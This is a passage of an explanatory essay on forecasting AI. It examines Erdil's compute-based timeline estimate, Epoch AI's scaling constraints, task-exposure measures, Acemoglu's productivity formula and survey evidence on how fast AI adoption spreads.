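- A learning algorithm that takes far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find. Evolution found one, and thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution can have done.

Developers already have the first three for most tasks. Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard chip for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which by Erdil's count is as much computation as a human brain does in 500 lifetimes. Such models still can't do everything people do, so they must lack the algorithm.

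Erdil therefore asks how much computation it will take to find the right algorithms. He assumes the answer lies between what developers have used so far, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and evolution's limit of 10⁴⁵. He treats it as equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within that range (a log-uniform distribution). He expects total computation to rise about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

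The table shows how the figure changes with the assumptions, before any halving. Only the first row is Erdil's own calculation.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Start at 10³⁰, limit 10⁴⁵, thousandfold rise | 3/15 = 20% |
| Start at 10²⁶ instead | 3/19 = 16% |
| Limit of 10⁴⁰ instead | 3/10 = 30% |
| Hundredfold rise instead | 2/15 = 13% |
| Half of the probability within the next five orders | ½ × 3/5 = 30% |
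| Nine-tenths of the probability above 10⁴⁰ | 1/10 × 3/10 = 3% |

Moving the ends of the range makes only a moderate difference. The shape of the distribution matters far more, and an even spread just expresses ignorance. A biologist who thinks researchers will have to repeat much of evolution's work might choose the last row. A computer scientist might put most of the probability near the start of the range, arguing that evolution searched blindly while researchers think about what to try next.

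What counts as search is also unclear. Much of the industry's computation goes into answering customers' queries, which finds no new algorithms. But Erdil notes that developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training, and that one training run can serve millions of copies. He therefore thinks the true probability is significantly above 10%.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year and that of the largest training runs fivefold. At those rates, computation has risen between about fivefold and fifteenfold since Erdil wrote in March 2025, which uses up roughly one order of magnitude and leaves 14. The search is not over, because OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take its staff two to four hours. By the same calculation, two of the 14 remaining orders could still be covered before the end of 2030,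 which gives a probability of 14%, or 7% after halving.

The estimate has therefore gone down even though AI has improved a great deal in the meantime, which is a serious defect. The calculation treats the search as all or nothing, so partial success can't raise the estimate. It works as an argument against putting the chance close to zero, but a forecaster who has evidence of progress should use that evidence too.

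Another part of Erdil's argument has held up better. Erdil expected machines to catch up with people sooner in scientific reasoning than in physical skills, because perception and movement evolved over a very long time, while abstract reasoning has had little time to evolve. GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved open problems in mathematics. But mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, so this success doesn't show that Erdil's evolutionary explanation is right.

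Arguments from resources typically go wrong by assuming that an ability will arrive as soon as there is enough hardware for it. Erdil recounts that in 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper at their usual rate, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Ten H100 chips now match his figure for the brain, but nobody thinks that having ten of them is enough to produce human-level AI.

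Erdil's reasoning is compatible with a long timeline. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. That fits the calculation fairly well, since half of the 15 orders of magnitude is 7.5, which would take about 19 years at 2.5-fold growth a year.

### What supply permits and what firms will pay for

All of this assumes that computation keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examines whether the largest training runs could continue to grow fourfold a year until the end of the decade, and estimates separately what each of several limits would allow.

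| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
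| Unavoidable delays between training steps | similar networks of chips to today's | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, will probably be feasible by 2030, and that power is the most likely limit. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expects chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch AI expects US data centres to have about 30 GW for AI by then, and the best-placed company to be able to put 26% of it, or 8 GW, into a single run.

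Eight is more than six, but the margin is smaller than exploratory engineering requires. Slightly slower progress in chip efficiency would reverse the result.

The study also gives no evidence that anyone will start such a run. It describes what could happen "if pursued" and does not cover investment decisions. Developers sometimes choose not to train at a scale they could probably reach. Until 2025, each numbered GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern, only about twice what Grok 4 took. OpenAI broke the pattern instead, after its very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people.

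It is easy to confuse what is feasible with what is likely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, says that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030", then that continued growth is "feasible". It examines investment as well as hardware, so the stronger wording may be justified. A reader still has to check which of the two claims the evidence supports, and include in the forecast investor sentiment and regulation, which Epoch AI lists among the things that could break the trend.

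So far, the evidence on willingness to pay is strong. The 2024 study suggested that investors might be persuaded if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, to over $40 billion a year later. Growth at a steady rate between those figures would mean about $24 billion in revenue over the year. That total covers all of OpenAI's products, so it meets the test only loosely.

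Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. But most of the lenders wanted a guarantor. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the loans for chips, and Google supports the leases on the data centres. The $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's support carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the rest.

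The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel of executives from three companies that rent out computing power. Both accounts may be right, since a company without a backer like Google or Broadcom will find it harder to borrow.

Developers also have reasons to hold back. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how they often have to buy computing power before they know how many customers they will have. Buying too much cuts into their margins, and buying too little drives customers to competitors. Buying too little currently seems the greater risk, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that demand for AI output, measured in tokens, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold.

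Growth in AI companies' computing power should become harder to sustain later in the decade. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer do that, fourfold annual growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

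*Slowdown After 2028* projects that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018 but may stop contributing after 2027.

None of this rules out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute tripled every year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it would reach that level by the end of 2030. To turn the supply study into a forecast, one would multiply the chance that the run is feasible by the chance that somebody pays for it if it is. With illustrative values of 80% and 50%, the forecast would be 40%.

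### Claims that something is impossible

A claim that AI can't do something covers every method, including those nobody has invented, but people usually defend it by describing only one. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on programmers' ability to write rules for every contingency. Erdil cites this as a prediction that deep learning overturned, because neural networks learn from examples instead of rules written by programmers. Frey and Osborne were closer to the truth in expecting computers to do best where success is easy to measure, as the gains from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics suggest.

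The book *Prediction Machines* (2018) described progress in AI as progress in statistical prediction. Erdil counts this as another failure because generative AI came next, but the description still fits, since a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. The mistake was to suppose that a machine that only predicts could not write software or prove theorems.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no language model would ever learn from text that pushing a table also moves whatever is on it. His reason was that nobody bothers to write this down. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. Someone who replies that a right answer isn't understanding is no longer making a claim about what the system can do.

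A sound argument that something is infeasible has to identify an obstacle that blocks every way of doing it. It must not imply that brains can't do things they plainly do, just as no valid argument against flight could have ruled out birds. This check doesn't help with tasks that people can't do either, such as predicting the weather on a particular day next year. The argument also needs a wide margin, this time between the least the task could require and the most anyone could supply.

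Epoch AI's figures are good enough for an argument of this kind. A training run of 10³³ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than the one that needs 6 GW, so with the technology expected for 2030 it would need 30,000 GW, or 25 times the generating capacity of the United States. Even if chips were ten times more efficient than Epoch AI expects, the run would need two and a half times that capacity. Nobody is going to do this run by 2030. But that conclusion is only about how much computation is possible by then, and better algorithms might provide the abilities people wanted from such a run with a small fraction of the computation.

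## Estimating how much work AI could do, and where it would pay

Anyone forecasting AI's effect on wages, employment or growth has to estimate how much of the economy's work AI could do. A model that drafts letters well, for example, affects only work that involves drafting letters or something similar. The usual measure is exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. Exposure doesn't take cost into account, so the forecaster also has to estimate where using AI would cost less than paying people.

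### From a list of tasks to a share of all work

An influential exposure estimate for language models comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, started from O\*NET, which then listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. People who knew the models well rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately, on the same scale:

| Score | Meaning |
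|---|---|
| 1 | A chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality |
| 0.5 | A chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of a language model could |
| 0 | Neither could |

An occupation's exposure score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double. Suppose an insurance clerk has two core tasks, drafting letters (1) and looking up claims in the company's database (0.5), and one supplementary task, greeting visitors (0). The clerk's score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.6. Averaging the occupations' scores, weighted by employment or pay, gives a figure for the whole economy.

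A score of 1 means that a person with a chatbot could do the task in half the time or less, and that whoever receives the work would not notice or care. It does not mean that the chatbot can do the task alone, that the person will lose the job, or that an employer will pay for the tool. Eloundou and colleagues scored some tasks 0.5 because somebody would first have to invest in the software, not because AI would do half the task. These scores therefore don't show that 60% of the clerk's job will disappear.

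The estimate depends heavily on how much weight that software gets. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language models of the time. Giving full weight to software that developers might build raises this to 49%, while half weight gives 19%, the figure Eloundou and colleagues emphasise. They say they make no prediction about when anyone will develop or adopt such tools.

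The ratings are also rather noisy. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone was enough, but they would have agreed on 75% by chance, because each rated it enough for only about 15% of tasks. They agreed much better on whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues warn that the raters knew AI better than they knew most of the jobs, and that ignoring how important each task is to an occupation made barbers look fairly exposed.

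Other researchers define exposure differently. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if available technology can perform or reorganise a substantial part of it well, reliably and cheaply enough, while measures of "observed exposure" count tasks people already use AI for. If an exposure figure already includes costs, multiplying it by the share of tasks worth automating counts the costs twice.

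### Two estimates that people mistook for forecasts

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs could move abroad within a decade or two. He scored occupations by whether the work required people to be in a particular place or to meet others face to face. Blinder said he was estimating how many jobs could move, not how many would. People debating free trade nevertheless treated his estimate as a forecast that America was about to lose tens of millions of jobs.

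In 2019 another economist, Adam Ozimek, checked what had happened to 26 of the occupations Blinder had considered most vulnerable. Fifteen had grown and eleven had shrunk, and together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. Blinder was right that people could do much of this work remotely, but employers often let Americans do it from home.

Much the same happened to Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on features such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion each job required. An occupation was "high risk" if the model gave it a probability above 70% of being automatable,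 "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually go, but newspapers reported that robots would take nearly half of jobs.

US unemployment in 2019 was the lowest in half a century. This doesn't refute the 47%, because people who lose a job to a machine can find another one, and because two decades from 2013 end in 2033. A better test is whether people in the occupations with high scores were more likely to become unemployed. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a comparison of several measures like this with unemployment risk in broad groups of occupations from 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1% of the variation, so it was almost no help in predicting which workers were at risk in that decade. Arntz and colleagues, who looked at the tasks within each job instead of whole occupations,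 had put only about 9% of US jobs at high risk, and their measure explained 10.7%.

### Fixed costs and scale

Svanberg and colleagues also tested whether automating work with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, would pay. They give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. A camera and a trained model could in principle do this checking and save the bakery about $14,000 a year.

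A system like this has a large fixed cost, which is the same whether it replaces one worker or a thousand. Svanberg and colleagues assume $1,765,000 to build it and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, with future costs discounted at 5% a year, that comes to about $2.9 million. The time each baker spends checking costs about $13,000 in wages over the same period, so the firm would need about 220 bakers to break even, not counting data or computing costs. Svanberg and colleagues call this number the minimum viable scale.

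They applied the same comparison to 414 vision tasks across US businesses and found that automation would be cheaper for tasks that make up 23% of the wages companies pay for vision work. Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of US pay, so the tasks worth automating account for about 0.4% of US pay.

The 23% depends on rough assumptions, including an engineering cost taken from a single case study and applied to every task. Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions one at a time, and none of the changes raised the share above 33%. They then assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team. The bakery firm would still need about 55 bakers for automation to pay, and the share for the whole economy would rise only to 49%, because most firms don't have enough of any one task to justify the expense.

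A supplier that sells the same system to thousands of bakeries can spread the fixed cost over all of them. Companies already do something like this with language models, renting them to thousands of firms that then don't need to train their own. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* therefore separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for a particular use. The bakery or its supplier still has to pay for the customising, but that may cost far less than $1.8 million if the model needs little more than written instructions. The 23% estimate did not cover language models and could easily be too pessimistic for them.

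Accuracy is also expensive. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, the error rate falls with the amount of training data raised to the power of 0.12, so halving the errors takes about 320 times as much data. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, therefore let firms in their model stop at a middling accuracy and leave the remaining work to people. They find that about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating at the level of a single firm, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one service supplies the whole economy. Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last in many jobs, because the final gains in accuracy can cost far more than the labour they would save.

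### The cost of checking

Somebody usually has to find out whether the AI's work is any good, and exposure scores say little about how long that takes. Let W be the cost of having a person do the task, c the cost of the AI's attempt, k the cost of checking it, and p the AI's success rate. If the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from scratch, using AI saves money when

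c + k + (1 − p)W < W, or c + k < pW

If a task takes a person an hour, and an AI does it correctly 70% of the time at negligible cost, the AI is worth using only if checking its work takes less than 42 minutes. The person still has to redo 30% of the tasks, which adds an average of 18 minutes to each. A clerk who can check a letter in 10 minutes would therefore spend an average of 28 minutes per letter, saving more than half the time. A lawyer who has to look up every case cited in a memo might need 45 minutes to check it. The lawyer would then spend an average of 63 minutes per memo, which is longer than writing it without the AI, even though the AI usually gets the memo right.

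Checking can still be worthwhile when the success rate is higher. With 99% success and a 10-minute check, skipping the check saves money only if an undetected error costs less than about 18 hours of work. A wrong date in an internal newsletter costs less than that, but a wrong dose on a prescription can cost far more. Automation can therefore pay for one task and not for another with the same exposure score and success rate.

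### From tasks to economic growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu combined estimates like these into a figure for the whole economy in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the percentage saved times that part's share of the economy. If bread is 1% of output and becomes 10% cheaper to make, productivity rises by 0.1%. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes.

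About 20% of US work, weighted by pay, is exposed to language models according to the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% serves as the share of exposed work where automation pays, so AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of work. For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one with customer-service staff and one with professional writing, and got 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. (The published version says no more than 0.66%.)

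Because the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the result. The following variations are illustrative:

| Share exposed | Share worth automating | Total cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 15% | 0.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 15% | 2.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 15% | 7.2% |

The last result is ten times Acemoglu's, although it assumes no greater saving on each task. The difference comes entirely from how many tasks AI could help with and how often using it would pay, the two inputs researchers know least about. Acemoglu's figures for these inputs also cover different uses of AI, since the 20% is for tasks that a person could do faster with a language model, whereas the 23% is for tasks where a purpose-built vision system could replace the person.

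*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula and reaches a figure nearly ten times higher. Aghion and Bunel multiply 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 to get 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The 0.60 comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. The 0.40 is the average of three experiments, including one on programming that Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. With the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, the estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

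Their estimate of 0.50 for the share worth automating is harder to defend. They reasonably object that Acemoglu holds this share at 23% for a decade in which AI will get cheaper. But they derive 50% from the price of computing, which has been falling by about 22% a year, and computing is a minor part of the cost of the systems that Svanberg and colleagues studied. Even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering, the share reached only 49%. Cheaper computing alone would not raise it to 50%, although general models that need little customising might.

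Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain will be 1.3 points a year, and if it matches the US digital boom around 2000, 0.8 points. This assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is much of what people disagree about. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, accounts for likely adoption rates as well as exposure and savings, and estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also combines Acemoglu's framework with a timeline for adoption based on earlier technologies. Acemoglu's calculation has no separate step for adoption, so its 4.6% in effect assumes that companies take up every profitable use within the decade.

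### If AI's abilities keep growing

Erdil objects that Acemoglu's calculation treats AI's abilities as fixed. He accepts about 0.7% as a reasonable estimate for a technology that could be summed up as "LLMs, but better". But he thinks most of the economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot do at all today. Some of the exposure ratings are now out of date. Eloundou and colleagues found lower exposure in jobs that depend on science and critical thinking, but language models have since solved open problems in mathematics.

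Acemoglu's defenders can reply that greater exposure alone would not raise his estimate much. If AI could help with every task in the economy tomorrow, his other inputs would still give a gain of only 1.00 × 0.23 × 15%, or about 3.5% over ten years. For a much larger gain, most uses would also have to be profitable, and each would have to save far more than 15%. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on the tasks still to come, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An ability that arrives in the ninth year of a ten-year estimate can also add little to it. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to reorganise around it.

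This reply works against someone who changes only the exposure figure, but it is weaker against Erdil's broader point, because better AI would probably raise all the inputs together. A system that can do a whole job reliably covers more tasks, needs less customising and saves more of the worker's time. The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate omits AI's effect on the production of new ideas, which could raise growth permanently. Acemoglu's 0.7% is therefore best understood as a projection for a decade in which AI remains roughly as capable as it was when he wrote, and it is little guide to how likely such a decade is.

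### Putting workers' ratings into the calculation

Mertens and colleagues replaced part of the guesswork about exposure with a direct test. They had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which were 63% of all tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

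Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. The success rate fell by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length, a much smaller decline than METR found in its software tasks.

Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a set of tasks. The length of task the best models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But the curve is so flat that a small improvement produces a large change in length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the rise in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace holds, the models will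 meet the standard of an average worker on 85% to 96% of the tasks by 2030.

The 63% can't replace the 20% in Acemoglu's formula, because many of the added tasks qualify with a time saving of only a tenth, while Eloundou and colleagues required half. The success rates are more relevant to the saving per task. Suppose the AI succeeds 92% of the time, near the middle of the range Mertens and colleagues project for minimally sufficient work in 2030, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task. The saving on labour is then 92% − 20% = 72%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. With his other inputs unchanged, the gain over ten years rises from 0.7% to 1.9%.

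Even that overstates what AI could do in a company, because the survey gave the models all the information they needed in a short prompt. A company may have to gather that information from several databases and colleagues, which Mertens and colleagues warn may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. They also caution that they measured what AI can do, not whether anyone uses it, and they did not estimate whether using it would pay. They describe their projections as an upper bound, since progress may slow, and expect the cost of fitting AI into a business to hold back small firms most.

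## Estimating how fast feasible uses spread

A use of AI can be feasible and profitable and still spread slowly. An insurer that would save money by letting a model draft its letters may not know this, or may wait for a rival to try it first. A forecast for a particular year therefore requires a separate estimate of this delay. That means finding out how far AI has already spread, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

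### What to count

The table's figures for adults come from the December 2026 *Economic Outlook* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as Nairametrics reports them. They are based on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, which the OECD developed with Google and the polling company Ipsos. The figures for firms and executives come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure for tasks comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude.

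| Measure | Figure | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at least occasionally | 60% to 75% | Adults in most OECD and G20 countries |
| Use it for work every day | under 10% | The same adults |
| Use any kind of AI | 69% | Firms in four countries |
| Hours of use | 1.5 a week | Senior executives |
| Tasks covered by actual use | 33% | Computer and mathematical occupations |
| See no effect on productivity so far | 89% | Firms in four countries |

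Because the rows count different things, someone could accurately cite the first to argue that AI is already everywhere and the last to argue that it has changed almost nothing.

The hours explain much of the difference. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first gives an implied gain of about 25% for each hour of AI use. If everyone in a firm used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives do, the same calculation would give a productivity gain of about 0.9% (3.75% × 25%). A finance director could easily miss a rise of that size in sales per employee, since sales vary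 by more than that for other reasons.

The figure for daily use also needs care, because it seems to be a share of all adults, including students and pensioners. If 60% of adults have jobs, a tenth of adults is equal in number to a sixth of workers. That is still a small minority, but a forecaster who compared the OECD's figure with a survey of employees would mistake the change of denominator for growth.

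Estimates of how many firms use AI are even harder to compare. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten. According to OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, less than a third of the 69% in the table. For the United States alone, the World Bank estimated about 40% for 2025, according to Nairametrics, while the Census Bureau's surveys gave 18% and, eight months later, 22%.

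Part of the difference comes from which firms each survey covers. The OECD's 20% covers enterprises with ten or more employees, and the figure for those with at least 250 is 52%, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Industry matters as much as size, with the European Commission's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform giving 57.3% for information and communication firms and 19.1% for manufacturers. The results also depend on the survey question. A firm where one marketer makes pictures with AI counts as a user if the question is about any use, but probably not if it is about producing the firm's goods or services.

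The most useful series for a forecast is usually one in which the same kind of respondent has answered the same question several times, even if another survey is larger. The OECD's figure for individuals who used generative AI was 37% in 2025, and its December 2026 figure was 60% to 75%. These figures come from different surveys, so they don't show that use nearly doubled in a year.

Executives expect AI use to deepen within firms more than they expect it to spread to new ones. Yotzov and colleagues found that 75% expect their firms to use AI within three years, only 6 percentage points more than already do. But they expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% in that time, compared with almost nothing in the previous three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. Executives know their own businesses, but they have no record of forecasting AI's effects,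 and American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

### Observed exposure

Surveys don't show which tasks people use AI for, but AI companies can see this in their own records. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) uses Anthropic's records to construct a measure called observed exposure. It starts from the theoretical exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and counts only the tasks that people use Claude for at work.

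Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if its theoretical score is above zero and enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's traffic. A covered task gets full weight if the AI does it automatically and half weight if the AI only assists a person. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of these values, weighted by how much time its workers spend on each task.

An insurance clerk might spend 50% of the day drafting letters, 30% looking up claims and 20% greeting visitors. If people use Claude as an assistant for letters but not to look up claims, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If an insurer connects Claude to its claims database and lets it do the lookups unaided, the figure rises by 30 points to 55%.

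For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Some of that gap reflects slow adoption. For example, Claude might well be able to help pharmacies authorise drug refills faster, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anybody use it for this. They say feasible uses may not appear for reasons such as legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result.

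The gap would not close completely even if everyone adopted AI, because the measure counts assistance as half. If every programmer in America used Claude as an assistant for every task, and never let it work alone, their observed exposure would be only 50%. So the share of tasks people use AI for, out of those it could help with, could be well above 33%.

The measure exaggerates in another respect, because it counts a task as covered when enough use appears in the data, whether that use comes from most people in the occupation or from a few enthusiasts. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, 75%, but this doesn't show that AI does three-quarters of programming, or even that three-quarters of programmers have tried Claude.

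Records from a single company also miss everything people do with other companies' products. Claude is popular with programmers, so Anthropic's data probably cover programming more fully than, say, the work of a sales department that uses Microsoft's Copilot. The 30% of workers with no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have jobs whose tasks appeared too rarely to meet Anthropic's minimum, and some of them may be using another chatbot. A second company's data would help. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Google study of 15 million conversations from more than 150 countries, across the Gemini app, Google's AI search and the service it sells to developers. But even records from every AI company would leave out the work people do without AI, which a forecaster needs to know to calculate the share of all work that involves AI.

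Usage records also don't show how much a user relies on the answer. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) point out in *Who Delegates to AI?* that the same log entry could come from idle curiosity or from someone who depends on the tool. They looked instead for evidence that people had set AI up to do a task repeatedly. Users of AI agents often write "skill files", text files of instructions for a particular job, and many publish them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Lee and colleagues collected 3.8 million of these files, filtered them to about 888,000 work-related ones, and measured how closely their descriptions matched some 18,000 O\*NET tasks.

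The matches corresponded more closely to what AI can technically do than to what people chat with it about. Lee and colleagues suggest that people take the trouble to configure an agent only where it can do the work reliably, but will ask a chatbot about anything because asking takes so little effort. Among occupations that need at least a master's degree, however, the better-paid ones had fewer matches. Their work may be harder to specify in advance, or well-paid professionals may have more freedom to decide whether to hand it over. The files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and the index ranks occupations against one another but doesn't measure what share of an occupation's work agents do.

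Evidence that observed exposure predicts changes in employment is thin so far. Official US projections of an occupation's growth to 2034 are 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship. But those projections are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory say that earlier editions improved little on a simple extension of past trends. They found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on surveys in 14 countries, also finds no widespread displacement, but the risk appears larger for people early in their careers.

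### Why AI might take decades to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages: the invention of new methods such as language models, innovation (turning them into products), adoption, and diffusion. Each stage has its own limits, so faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the rest. Their argument would still apply if AI's abilities grew much faster than they expect.

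Safety sets the strictest limits on products. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways nobody notices during testing. The hospital software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

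Developers can't always fix this by testing faster. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because each round had to happen safely on real roads. Customer service is less dangerous, but mistakes still cost money, and much of what an agent would need to know is known to employees but not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor think many organisations will have to learn this separately, since they won't want to share sensitive data.

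People and firms also need time to change how they work, even when a company can release software to the whole world in a day. IT-Online reports that small businesses often lack the money or skills for AI, are unsure about the law, or struggle to connect it to their existing systems. Among people aged 55 to 74, 14% use generative AI, and 43% say they see no need for it. According to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, nearly 60% of people in the United States, Britain and Canada also told the OECD that they were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI.

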